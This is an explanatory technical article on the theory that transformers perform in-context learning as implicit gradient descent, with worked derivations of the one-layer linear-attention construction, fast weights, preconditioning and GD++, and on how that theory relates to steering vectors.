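# In-context learning as implicit gradient descent, and its link to steering vectors

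## The terms and the three links in the argument

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve at a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to the numbers stored in the model. Machine learning normally changes those numbers through gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to reduce the model's errors. In 2022 and 2023, several research groups argued that in-context learning resembles this process, and that a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) can carry out something like gradient descent while it processes a prompt. Around the same time, researchers who wanted to control language models found that they could change a model's output by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its intermediate results. Later papers connected the two findings. The strongest version of the claim is that a prompt with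 examples, a steering vector and a step of training are interchangeable ways of changing what a model does.

### Learning from a prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt, without changing the model's weights. Each prompt ended with a query, the input the model had to answer. In few-shot prompts, the query followed as many demonstrations (inputs paired with their answers) as would fit, typically 10 to 100. One-shot prompts had a single demonstration, and zero-shot prompts had none, only an instruction in plain language before the query.

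*In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "gaot → goat, sakne → snake, brid →", to which a language model can answer "bird". The prompt contains two demonstrations and a query, but never states the task.

Much of the theory rests on prompts made of numbers instead of words. In the prompt "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →", for example, the demonstrations fit the rule $y = 3x$, so the answer is 12. Finding a rule that fits pairs of numbers is called regression. Theorists use it because they can calculate what a known learning algorithm would answer and compare that with the network's answer. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues mostly used ten demonstrations per prompt, each pairing an input of ten numbers with an answer of one number. They drew a new hidden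 rule for every prompt, so their networks could not succeed by memorizing rules. ICLR Blogposts' *Understanding in-context learning in transformers* (2024) explains this setting step by step, with code.

A model that answers the spelling prompt with "bird" learned that spelling in pre-training, but it has to get the number 3 in the regression prompt from the demonstrations. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as a way to "efficiently activate the knowledge learned in pre-training", which fits the spelling prompt well but the regression prompt rather badly. A theory of in-context learning based on one kind of prompt may therefore not apply to the other.

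### Weights, activations and gradient steps

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular prompt. Each layer produces one activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). In the smallest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, each of these vectors has 768 numbers.

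A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. For the token it is working on, it computes a vector $q$, and for every token it can draw on, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all by multiplying activations by weight matrices. The dot product of $k_i$ and $q$ scores how relevant token $i$ is, a function named softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by those shares. (The field's name for $q$ is also "query", an unlucky clash with the query at the end of the prompt.) After attention comes a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, both parts add their output to the activation and do not replace it:

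$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \text{attention}(h_1, \dots, h_N), \qquad h_j \leftarrow h_j + \text{feedforward}(h_j).$$

An activation is therefore a running sum, and an experimenter can add an extra term to it. Linear attention drops the softmax and weights each value by the plain dot product, so its output is $\sum_i v_i (k_i \cdot q)$. Many of the exact results in this literature hold only for linear attention.

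A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is. For a model with one weight, $y = wx$, and $N$ demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, the usual choice is half the average squared error:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2.$$

A gradient step moves $w$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, by an amount that depends on a learning rate $\eta$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta \cdot \frac{x_1 (y_1 - w x_1) + \dots + x_N (y_N - w x_N)}{N}.$$

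Suppose the demonstrations are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, the weight $w$ starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.2. One step of gradient descent raises $w$ to 1.5. The loss falls from 11.25 to about 2.8, and the answer to the query 4 rises from 0 to 6. A second step raises the answer to 9, and each further step halves the remaining distance to the correct answer, 12. Fine-tuning a language model applies the same procedure to its stored weights, with a loss on the words it predicts.

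According to the gradient-descent account of in-context learning, a transformer with fixed weights can take in the same two demonstrations and return 6, the answer the one-weight model would give after one gradient step. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) call this general sort of learning "implicit" in *Learning without training*. An implicit weight update is a change to the weights that nobody makes but that, if made, would give the same output without the demonstrations.

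### Steering vectors

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes an activation $h$ while the model runs:

$$h \to h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is a single number that sets its strength.

The term "steering vector" comes from *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) and originally had a narrower meaning than it has now. According to Subramani's retrospective, *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), a vector originally counted as a steering vector for a sentence only if the model produced exactly that sentence when the vector was added. A 2019 project of Subramani's had done much the same with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced.

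To find such a vector for GPT-2, Subramani and colleagues froze the model, started with random numbers, and adjusted the vector by gradient descent to make the target sentence as probable as possible. The results depended on where they added the vector. In layers 6 and 7 of the model's 12, the output matched the target almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts. The score was 34 at the input to the first layer and 7 just before the output.

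To change a sentence's sentiment, they then averaged the steering vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, did the same for 100 negative ones, and added the difference between the averages to the sentence's vector. At strength 1, "the taste is excellent!" came out unchanged. At 1.5, the model produced "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and at 2 it produced "the taste is unpleasant."

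Today "steering vector" covers any vector that people add to activations to change behaviour, and the common method of making one no longer uses optimization. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes running the model on two contrasting sets of inputs, recording the activation at the last token of each input, and subtracting one set's average from the other's. The result is a difference-of-means vector, and computing it involves no gradient. In the 2022 work, the experimenters did use gradient descent to find the vectors, but they ran it from outside the model. Whether a model performs gradient descent on its own prompt is a separate question.

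### Three links, and why none follows from another

The case for connecting prompts, steering and training has three parts:

1. Learning from demonstrations works like gradient descent on those demonstrations.
2. A vector can capture the effect of demonstrations. Researchers take it from a run that has demonstrations in the prompt and insert it into a run that has none, and the model then does the task.
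3. Adding a vector to an activation can have the same effect as a gradient step on the model's weights.

These look like the sides of a triangle, where any two would fix the remaining one. They are logically separate.

Even if demonstrations act like a gradient step, a single steering vector may not reproduce their effect. In the example above, the step raised $w$ by 1.5, which adds 6 to the answer when the query is 4 and 15 when the query is 10, so no fixed addition to the answer works for both. In a deep network, later layers may turn one inserted vector into different outputs for different queries, so a single vector might still work, but that depends on the network and does not follow from gradient descent. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Transmuting prompts into weights*. The exact effect of a prompt varies from token to token, so they had to average it to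 get a reusable vector.

Even if a vector captures what demonstrations do, the model may not be doing gradient descent on them. It may have learned to unscramble words during earlier training on ordinary text, and the demonstrations may only determine which skill it uses. An activation that marks the task as "unscramble" would then account for the whole effect, without anything having reduced an error on the demonstrations. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) suggests that real language models do something like this, identifying the task and relying on prior knowledge of it.

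One version of the link between steering and gradient steps follows from simple algebra. Many network components compute $Wh + b$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and $b$, the bias, is a stored vector. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector to the output is the same as changing $b$. So a gradient step that changes only $b$ adds a fixed vector, with the learning rate corresponding to $\alpha$. This holds for any network with biases, including one that learns nothing from its prompt, so it cannot support a claim about in-context learning. It also covers only a small part of training, because a step that changes $W$ by $\delta W$ shifts the output by $\delta W h$, which depends on $h$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) accounts for this by letting the added term depend on the activation, which broadens steering beyond adding a fixed vector.

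Two of the links together do not establish the third, because "gradient descent" can refer to steps on different weights. In the work of von Oswald and colleagues, the step improves a small linear model implicit in the transformer's computation, like the $w$ of the regression example. In the link between steering and training, the step changes the transformer's own weights. Shen and colleagues use separate symbols for the two kinds of gradient descent. Showing that demonstrations act like a step on an implicit $w$, and that a steering vector acts like a step on the transformer's bias, would therefore not show that demonstrations act like the steering vector.

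### "Can", "does" and "does in language models"

Confusion also arises because authors differ in how much they claim. Von Oswald and colleagues use italics in their headings to distinguish two claims: linear attention *can* emulate gradient descent, and trained transformers *do* mimic it. The first requires only that suitable weights exist, and one can show this by writing them down by hand, while the second is about what training finds. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) explains that the second claim needs further argument because a transformer can implement many algorithms, but each needs particular weights, and it is not obvious that training will find them.

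Language models are a further step away, and Shen and colleagues describe the gap with two hypotheses. Under the weaker one, for a given task, some transformer weights exist that make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. Under the stronger one, the equivalence holds for any weights produced by ordinary pretraining and for any well-defined task. They concede that this version may be too strong for anyone to defend, but their point about training still holds. Experimenters train the small regression networks on prompts of exactly the form they later test, a series of demonstrations followed by a query. A language model is trained to predict the next word of ordinary text, not explicitly to learn from demonstrations.

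Von Oswald and colleagues write that their findings cover small transformers and simple regression problems, and that they expect to explain only part of a complex process. Yet their opening hypothesis covers transformers trained on autoregressive tasks in general, which involve predicting the next item in a sequence and include language modelling. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) make the claim explicitly for language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, where they test GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and propose to understand in-context learning as "implicit finetuning".

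The evidence for the other two links starts at different points on this scale. For the link involving task-carrying vectors, researchers first extracted the vectors from working language models, so evidence for "does" came early and the theory followed. For the link between steering and gradient steps, the algebra of the bias term establishes a narrow "can". Broader claims rest on approximations that researchers can check only by experimenting on real models.

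### How the links came together

The gradient-descent papers appeared close together, beginning in 2022, when Garg and colleagues showed that transformers can learn linear functions from prompts. Akyürek and colleagues then built weights by hand that carry out a gradient step over several layers, and von Oswald and colleagues found a much simpler construction that needs only one layer of linear attention. The paper by von Oswald and colleagues calls the trained networks mesa-optimizers, a term from 2019 for a trained model that itself runs an optimization process. It links its results to meta-learning, the study of how systems learn to learn, but doesn't mention steering anywhere, although the term was already in print. In late 2023 Hendel and colleagues (task vectors) and Todd and colleagues (function vectors) extracted vectors from language models that could stand in for demonstrations.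 Li and colleagues explicitly connected these vectors to gradient descent in 2024. They treated an extracted activation as if it were a set of weights in training, and tried to improve it with methods borrowed from gradient descent. In 2025 Dherin and colleagues rewrote the effect of a prompt as an implicit weight update with a matrix part and a vector part, and likened the vector part to steering vectors. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) started from steering in *COLD-STEER*, and built their steering vector by estimating how one gradient step on a few examples would shift the model's activations.

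## How one attention layer can carry out a gradient step

Proposition 1 in von Oswald et al. gives four small matrices that make one layer of linear attention compute the result of one gradient step. The short proof depends on treating the gradient step as a change to the data, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

### Changing the labels instead of the weights

Take a linear model $y = Wx$ and $N$ demonstrations, each with an input vector $x_i$ and an answer vector $y_i$, which machine learning calls a label. The loss is the one from the one-weight example, with vectors in place of single numbers:

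$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W x_i - y_i\rVert^2.$$

Differentiating with respect to $W$ and multiplying by $-\eta$ gives the change that one gradient step makes to the starting weights $W_0$:

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

Each term in the sum is an outer product, a column vector times a row vector, which gives a matrix. The column is the model's error on one demonstration, and the row is that demonstration's input.

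A transformer with fixed weights cannot overwrite $W_0$ with $W_0 + \Delta W$, but it can change activations, and the labels are among them. So von Oswald and colleagues rearrange the loss after the step:

$$L(W_0+\Delta W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W_0 x_i + \Delta W x_i - y_i\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W_0 x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)\rVert^2.$$

The right-hand side is the loss of the old weights on new data, in which $y_i - \Delta W x_i$ has replaced each label $y_i$. If the starting weights are zero, the new label is the part of the old one that the model has yet to learn. (The tutorial from ICLR Blogposts defines $\Delta W$ with the opposite sign, so its new labels have a plus where these have a minus.)

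### The four matrices

The construction puts each demonstration into a single token, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$, with the input on top and the label below. With inputs of ten numbers and labels of one, a token has 11 numbers. A layer of linear attention then updates every token by

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i\cdot q_j), \qquad k_i = W_K e_i,\quad q_j = W_Q e_j,\quad v_i = W_V e_i,$$

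where $P$ is the projection matrix that attention layers apply to their output. The matrices, written in blocks, are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}I.$$

$W_K$ and $W_Q$ keep the input and blank out the label, so $k_i = (x_i, 0)$ and $q_j = (x_j, 0)$, and their dot product is $x_i\cdot x_j$. $W_V$ computes $v_i = (0,\; W_0x_i - y_i)$, which is the starting model's error on demonstration $i$, placed in the label's position. Putting these together, the layer adds

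$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ (W_0x_i-y_i)(x_i\cdot x_j)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top x_j\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ -\Delta W x_j\end{pmatrix}$$

to token $j$. The input stays the same and the label becomes $y_j - \Delta W x_j$, as the rearranged loss requires. This proves the proposition.

The starting weights $W_0$ are part of $W_V$ and the learning rate is part of $P$, so both are fixed in the transformer and only $\Delta W$ depends on the prompt. $P$ also includes the number of demonstrations, so a layer built for ten would take a step twice as large if the prompt had twenty.

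### Reading the answer from the query token

The query has an input but no label, so its label position needs a starting value. The layer subtracts $\Delta W x_{\text{query}}$ from this value, but the prediction after a gradient step is $W_0x_{\text{query}} + \Delta W x_{\text{query}}$. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore start the position at $-W_0x_{\text{query}}$. After the layer it holds $-W_0x_{\text{query}} - \Delta Wx_{\text{query}}$, and multiplying by $-1$ gives the prediction. Transformers usually end with a projection matrix that can do this multiplication. If $W_0$ is zero, the position starts at zero.

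If the layer also computes a key and a value for the query token, the query acts as an extra demonstration with the made-up label $-W_0x_{\text{query}}$. The error on this demonstration is $W_0x_{\text{query}} - (-W_0x_{\text{query}}) = 2W_0x_{\text{query}}$, which makes the gradient step wrong. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid this by leaving the query token out of the keys and values, and note that this is unnecessary when $W_0$ is close to zero.

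Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, fill the position with $+W_0x_{\text{query}}$ instead. This makes the error on the false demonstration zero, so the query doesn't have to be removed. But their layer returns only $\Delta W x_{\text{query}}$, and they have to assume that the starting prediction is small enough to ignore.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt has two demonstrations, $x_1 = (1,0)$ with label 2 and $x_2 = (0,1)$ with label $-1$. The rule behind them is $y = 2a - b$ for an input $(a,b)$. Let the starting weights be zero and the learning rate 1. The query is $(1,1)$, so the three tokens are $(1,0,2)$, $(0,1,-1)$ and $(1,1,0)$.

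The values of the two demonstrations are $(0,0,-2)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The query's dot product with each key is 1, so the sum is $(0,0,-1)$, and multiplying by $\eta/N = 1/2$ gives $(0,0,-0.5)$. The query's label position goes from 0 to $-0.5$, and flipping the sign gives a prediction of 0.5. Ordinary gradient descent agrees, because

$$\Delta W = \tfrac12\big[\,2\,(1,0) - 1\,(0,1)\,\big] = (1,\,-0.5),$$

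and $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

The layer also changes the demonstrations while it answers the query. Their labels go from 2 to 1 and from $-1$ to $-0.5$. A second layer with identical matrices reads these smaller labels and takes another step:

| Query | After one layer | After two layers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

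The second layer can use the same matrices even when $W_0$ is not zero. It computes the error $W_0x_i - (y_i - \Delta Wx_i)$, which equals $(W_0+\Delta W)x_i - y_i$, the updated model's error on the original label. A stack of $K$ layers therefore takes $K$ gradient steps.

The error halves at each layer here because the two inputs are perpendicular and have length one. With a learning rate of 2, a single layer would give the correct output for all three queries, and with a learning rate above 4 the errors would grow from layer to layer. One step can also leave the error almost unchanged. If the second demonstration were $(0, 0.1)$ with label $-0.1$, the rule would be the same, but one layer with learning rate 1 would output $-0.005$ for the query $(0,1)$, where the correct output is $-1$. The change is this small because the step multiplies the demonstration's input by its error, and both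 are small.

### The dual form

The example arrived at 0.5 in two ways. Attention compared the query with each demonstration and added up the errors, weighted by similarity. Gradient descent first combined the demonstrations into $\Delta W$ and then applied it to the query. The two always agree, because

$$\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q).$$

This identity is called the dual form. Its left side has a weight matrix built from outer products, and its right side is linear attention over the examples used to build that matrix. In the earlier regression prompt, "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →", one gradient step with learning rate 0.2 gave the answer 6. In the dual form, the first demonstration contributes 1.2 of that and the second contributes 4.8.

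Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, applied the identity to ordinary training. Gradient descent adds one outer product to a layer's weights for every training input $x_t$, so after $T$ inputs the layer computes

$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(x_t\cdot x),$$

where $e_t$ is the error signal for that input, multiplied by the learning rate and with its sign reversed. Any linear layer that gradient descent has trained is therefore equivalent to its starting weights plus linear attention over its whole training history. The formula is exact but hardly practical, since it requires storing every training input. It also makes clear that an input perpendicular to all the training inputs gets the same output as before training. In the two-point example, deleting the second demonstration would leave the answer to $(0,1)$ at zero.

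Irie and colleagues say that none of this mathematics is new, and trace it to 1964 work by Aizerman and colleagues on the perceptron, an early neural network. That work led to kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with stored ones. A kernel is the function that scores how similar two inputs are, and the simplest is the dot product.

The dual form doesn't depend on squared error. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) shows that one gradient step on a network's final layer has the form of linear attention for any loss, and that the loss affects only the values. Squared error matters to Proposition 1 because its error term, $W_0x_i - y_i$, is linear in the token, so the fixed matrix $W_V$ can compute it. Other losses generally need a nonlinear function of $W_0x_i$, which $W_V$ alone cannot compute.

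### Fast weights

The idea of a network that changes weights while it runs is about three decades older than the gradient-descent account. *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes two networks, a slow one that learns by gradient descent and a fast one whose weights the slow one changes at every time step. The fast weights serve as short-term memory. One output for every fast weight would be too many for the slow network, so Schmidhuber also tried one output for each unit at either end of a connection, and changed each weight by the product of the outputs for the two units it connects. Together, these products form an outer product.

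In one experiment, the system received a stream of the letters A, B and C, and had to switch on its output at the first B after the latest A. It learned the task within 800 time steps using products, and within 300 using one output per weight. Schmidhuber's better-known 1992 article, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, presented the method as an alternative to recurrent networks, then the usual way to give a network memory.

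Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear attention is formally equivalent to these systems. Without the softmax, an attention layer can process its tokens one at a time and keep a running matrix:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_t q_t.$$

The stored matrices $W_K$, $W_Q$ and $W_V$ are the slow weights, and $W_t$ holds the fast weights. An ordinary transformer keeps every key and value, so its memory grows with the prompt, while $W_t$ stays the same size. Irie and Gershman observe that the equivalence means that without softmax, the growing memory has no advantage over the fixed-size one. With the matrices of Proposition 1, the fast weights contain $\Delta W$, up to sign and scale.

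The claim that a linear attention layer performs gradient descent is not very informative by itself, because every such layer, even one with random weights, does so on some loss. Irie and Gershman list the loss that each fast-weight rule reduces, and the plain additive rule is a gradient step on the loss $-v_t^\top W k_t$, which falls as the output for key $k_t$ lines up with $v_t$. The claim of von Oswald and colleagues is informative because it specifies the loss as the squared error on the demonstrations.

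Other designers have built that loss into the layer on purpose. The delta rule, which dates from 1960, subtracts what the memory already returns for a key before it stores the new value:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

*Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) derives the delta rule as one gradient step on the squared error for the current pair. Suppose a prompt gives the pair $(1,0)$ → 2 twice, with a learning rate of 1 and an empty memory. The additive rule stores the pair twice, so the memory returns 4 for the input $(1,0)$. With the delta rule, the memory returns 2, because the error is already zero the second time and the memory doesn't change.

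Schlag and colleagues had to modify attention to use the delta rule. Von Oswald and colleagues keep standard linear attention and use $W_V$ to compute the error. Each layer computes every error from the same starting weights, so it takes one gradient step on all the demonstrations together, whereas the delta rule takes a separate step for each.

### A longer construction with a standard transformer

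Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, had the same aim but kept the softmax and the feed-forward networks, and put inputs and labels in separate tokens, closer to how a language model receives them. They first showed that one transformer layer can do any of several simple operations: copy numbers from one token to another, multiply two matrices within a token, divide, or add and rescale. They then chained nine of these operations into a gradient step on one demonstration:

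1. Copy the input $x_1$ into the token that holds its label.
2. Compute the prediction $w\cdot x_1$.
3. Subtract the label to get the error.
4. Multiply the error by $x_1$.
5. Write the starting weights $w$ into spare space in the token.
6. Add a term for weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.
7. Subtract a multiple of the result from $w$ to get the new weights $w'$.
8. Copy $w'$ into the query's token.
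9. Compute $w'\cdot x_{\text{query}}$.

With one layer per operation, the gradient step takes nine layers regardless of the input's dimension, and the tokens must be large enough to hold several copies of the input. This construction processes demonstrations one at a time, so the number of layers grows with the number of demonstrations. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues processes all the demonstrations in a single layer.

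After step 8 of the longer construction, the query's activation contains the learned weights $w'$, which an experimenter could copy into another prompt to answer a different query. In the one-layer construction, the query token holds only its own input and answer, and the learned rule is spread over the keys and values of the demonstrations. So even among networks that perform gradient descent exactly, only some would have a single activation that carries the task.

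### What the one-layer construction assumes

The derivation needs dot products that can take any value. Softmax converts them into positive weights that sum to 1, so for a given set of demonstrations the layer's output stays within fixed bounds. In the two-point example, the correct answer to the query $(10,0)$ is 20. One gradient step gives 10, but a softmax layer with the same four matrices cannot give more than 1. The difference may matter less in long prompts. In simulations with normally distributed inputs, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) found that the output of softmax attention approaches that of a normalized linear version as the prompt lengthens.

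Each demonstration must also have its input and label in the same token, because attention pairs the key and value of one token, and here the key comes from the input and the value from the error. In ordinary text such as "brid → bird", the misspelling and its correction occupy different tokens, so an earlier layer would have to merge them by copying.

The model that learns is linear, $y = Wx$, so it cannot represent a curve. It can represent $y = 3x + 1$ only if every input includes a constant 1. The loss is squared error, which suits predicting numbers better than choosing between words. Von Oswald and colleagues do not analyse logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no answers. They refer readers to a 2022 construction by Zhmoginov and colleagues.

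A stack of several layers also needs every demonstration to be able to attend to all the others. GPT-style language models let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This doesn't affect a single layer, because the query comes last. With more layers, however, later demonstrations can't influence how the labels of earlier ones change, so the stack no longer matches ordinary gradient descent on the whole set.

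### What an existence proof establishes

The construction in Proposition 1 shows that a network with frozen weights can carry out gradient descent using one layer per step, a single attention head and no feed-forward network. Older theorems about what transformers can compute generally rely on very high numerical precision, very deep networks or an external memory tape, as Akyürek and colleagues note.

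The construction gives no reason to expect a transformer to use gradient descent rather than another method. Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a transformer of fixed depth can apply an exact formula for updating a regression solution with a new demonstration. This method needs wider activations, with a width that grows with the square of the length of each input vector, but it fits the same architecture. They say their theorems show what is sufficient to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm.

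Other choices of the four matrices also work, because the layer's output depends only on the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$. Multiplying the first product by any nonzero number and dividing the second by the same number leaves the output unchanged. A comparison with a trained network therefore has to use the products and correct for scale. Von Oswald and colleagues doubt that training would arrive at the nine-step construction, but their own is simple enough to compare with a trained layer number by number.

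## What linear transformers learn when trained on regression

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression prompts to see whether it would learn the matrices they had written down by hand. They used the prompts described earlier, each with ten demonstrations and a new hidden weight vector, which they called the teacher. Each input was ten random numbers between −1 and 1, and the labels contained no noise. Every training step used 2,048 new prompts.

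They compared the result with the hand-built layer of Proposition 1, which takes one gradient step from zero weights. That layer's only free parameter is the learning rate, which they set to the value with the lowest average loss on 10,000 tasks. Ten noiseless demonstrations are enough to determine the ten teacher weights exactly, but even the best single step removes only about half of the expected squared error. A trained layer that matches gradient descent therefore has to reproduce the remaining error as well.

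### The trained layer and one gradient step

On 10,000 validation tasks, the two layers had the same loss and gave almost the same prediction for each query. Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the layers' sensitivities, the derivatives of their predictions with respect to the query's input. Both layers are linear in the query, so each sensitivity is the weight vector that the layer has inferred from the demonstrations. The cosine similarity between the two weight vectors was close to 1 and the distance between them was close to zero, so they nearly matched in both direction and length.

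Two layers could agree on all this and still have different weights, so von Oswald and colleagues next compared the weights directly. After correcting the trained products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ for scale, they could recognise their construction in them by eye. They then averaged the trained and hand-built products, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the two original layers, whereas an average of two unrelated solutions would normally have a higher loss.

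Widening the range of the inputs raised the loss of both layers steeply and by the same amount, because a learning rate tuned for inputs up to 1 overshoots when the inputs are larger. Exact least squares, which computes the best-fitting weights directly, would not overshoot, so the shared failure is good evidence that the trained layer takes a gradient step. Multiplying the teacher's weights by a constant is a weaker test, because it multiplies the predictions of both gradient descent and least squares by that constant. The two layers also behaved alike on inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, which were not used in training.

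Finally, they applied each layer repeatedly, although they had tuned both for a single use. Both quickly diverged. The learning rate that works best for one step overshoots a little in the directions where the inputs vary most, and repetition makes the overshoot grow. When they multiplied every update by 0.75, the loss of both layers fell steadily over 50 applications.

### Why one layer ends up there

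A single layer of linear attention has few alternatives. Its output for the query is a sum of products, each with two factors from a demonstration and one from the query. The teachers are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the only useful products contain one label and one input from the demonstration. That leaves predictions of the form

$$\hat y = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,x_i^\top A\,x_{\text{query}},$$

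where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $A$ is a fixed matrix. If $A$ is the learning rate times the identity matrix, this is the plain gradient step from zero. Any other $A$ gives a preconditioned gradient step, which in the simplest case has a separate step size for each direction.

In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn and colleagues proved which $A$ minimizes the training loss. They assumed normally distributed inputs, with variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ along $d$ perpendicular directions, and a standard normal teacher. Along direction $i$, the expected squared error of a step of size $a_i$ is proportional to

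$$1 - 2a_i\lambda_i + a_i^2\Big(\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i^2 + \frac{\lambda_i}{n}\sum_k\lambda_k\Big),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives their formula:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac1n\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

If every variance is 1, all the step sizes equal $n/(n+d+1)$, and the best possible layer takes a plain gradient step. The step sizes differ if the inputs have two coordinates with variances 1 and 0.01. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best step sizes are about 1 and 91, close to the inverse variances, 1 and 100. Plain gradient descent uses one rate for both coordinates, and a rate of 1 would hardly move the second weight. With only ten demonstrations, the best step sizes drop to 0.83 and 8.9. In a sample this small, the coordinates will be correlated by chance, so some of the first coordinate's effect on the labels looks like an effect of the second, and a step size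 of 100 would magnify this error. The term $\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k$ limits the error by reducing the step sizes when $n$ is small.

The preconditioner is part of the layer's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. It reflects the average spread of inputs over all the training prompts and cannot adjust to the ten inputs in the current prompt.

Ahn and colleagues report a proof by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett that gradient descent on the layer's weights converges to the minimum given by the formula. This needed proof because the loss is not convex in the weights, so training could have become stuck elsewhere. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma found the minimizer for a different data distribution, and it also performs a step of gradient descent. Theory and experiment agree for one linear layer trained on random linear regression.

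### Deeper networks beat gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues trained two multi-layer linear transformers, a looped network that applies one layer twice and a five-layer network with separate weights. Both did better than hand-built networks that take one gradient step per layer. Early in training, they resembled gradient descent with the same number of steps, but the resemblance weakened as they began to outperform it.

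To describe what the networks had become, von Oswald and colleagues proposed a variant of gradient descent that they named GD++. Along with the usual change to the labels, each layer of GD++ transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j.$$

Here the columns of $X$ are the demonstrations' inputs, and $\gamma$ is a scalar. The query's input is transformed in the same way. One attention head can perform both operations in the same layer, with small additions to $W_V$ and $P$.

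The transformation makes the regression problem easier for gradient descent. The eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ measure how much the inputs vary along each direction, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest is the condition number. When the condition number is large, a learning rate small enough for the steepest direction is far too small for the flattest direction. When it is 1, one step with the right learning rate solves the problem exactly, as in the earlier example with two perpendicular inputs of length one.

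GD++ turns each eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks large eigenvalues more than small ones if $\gamma$ is suitable. For example, if the eigenvalues start at 9 and 1, and $\gamma$ at each layer is one third of the inverse of the largest current eigenvalue, the condition number falls from 9 to 4.3, 2.25, 1.38, 1.07 and 1.003 over five layers.

This also explains why one-layer networks showed no sign of GD++. A layer's changes to the inputs can affect the answer only if a later layer uses them, and a one-layer network has no later layer.

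### Was GD++ fitted to the result?

Von Oswald and colleagues introduced GD++ as a new algorithm after plain gradient descent had failed to match the trained network, and they tuned its free parameters to fit. With enough free parameters, many procedures could imitate a trained network without working like it.

GD++ needs only two numbers to model the looped network, a learning rate and $\gamma$. It needs ten for the five-layer network, though the last $\gamma$ has no effect on the answer. The five-layer network itself has 2,420 weights if its matrices are the same size as in the construction. GD++ still matched the trained networks' inferred weight vectors almost perfectly, and it also matched their loss on rescaled data. For the looped network, von Oswald and colleagues could again average the trained weights with the constructed ones without raising the loss.

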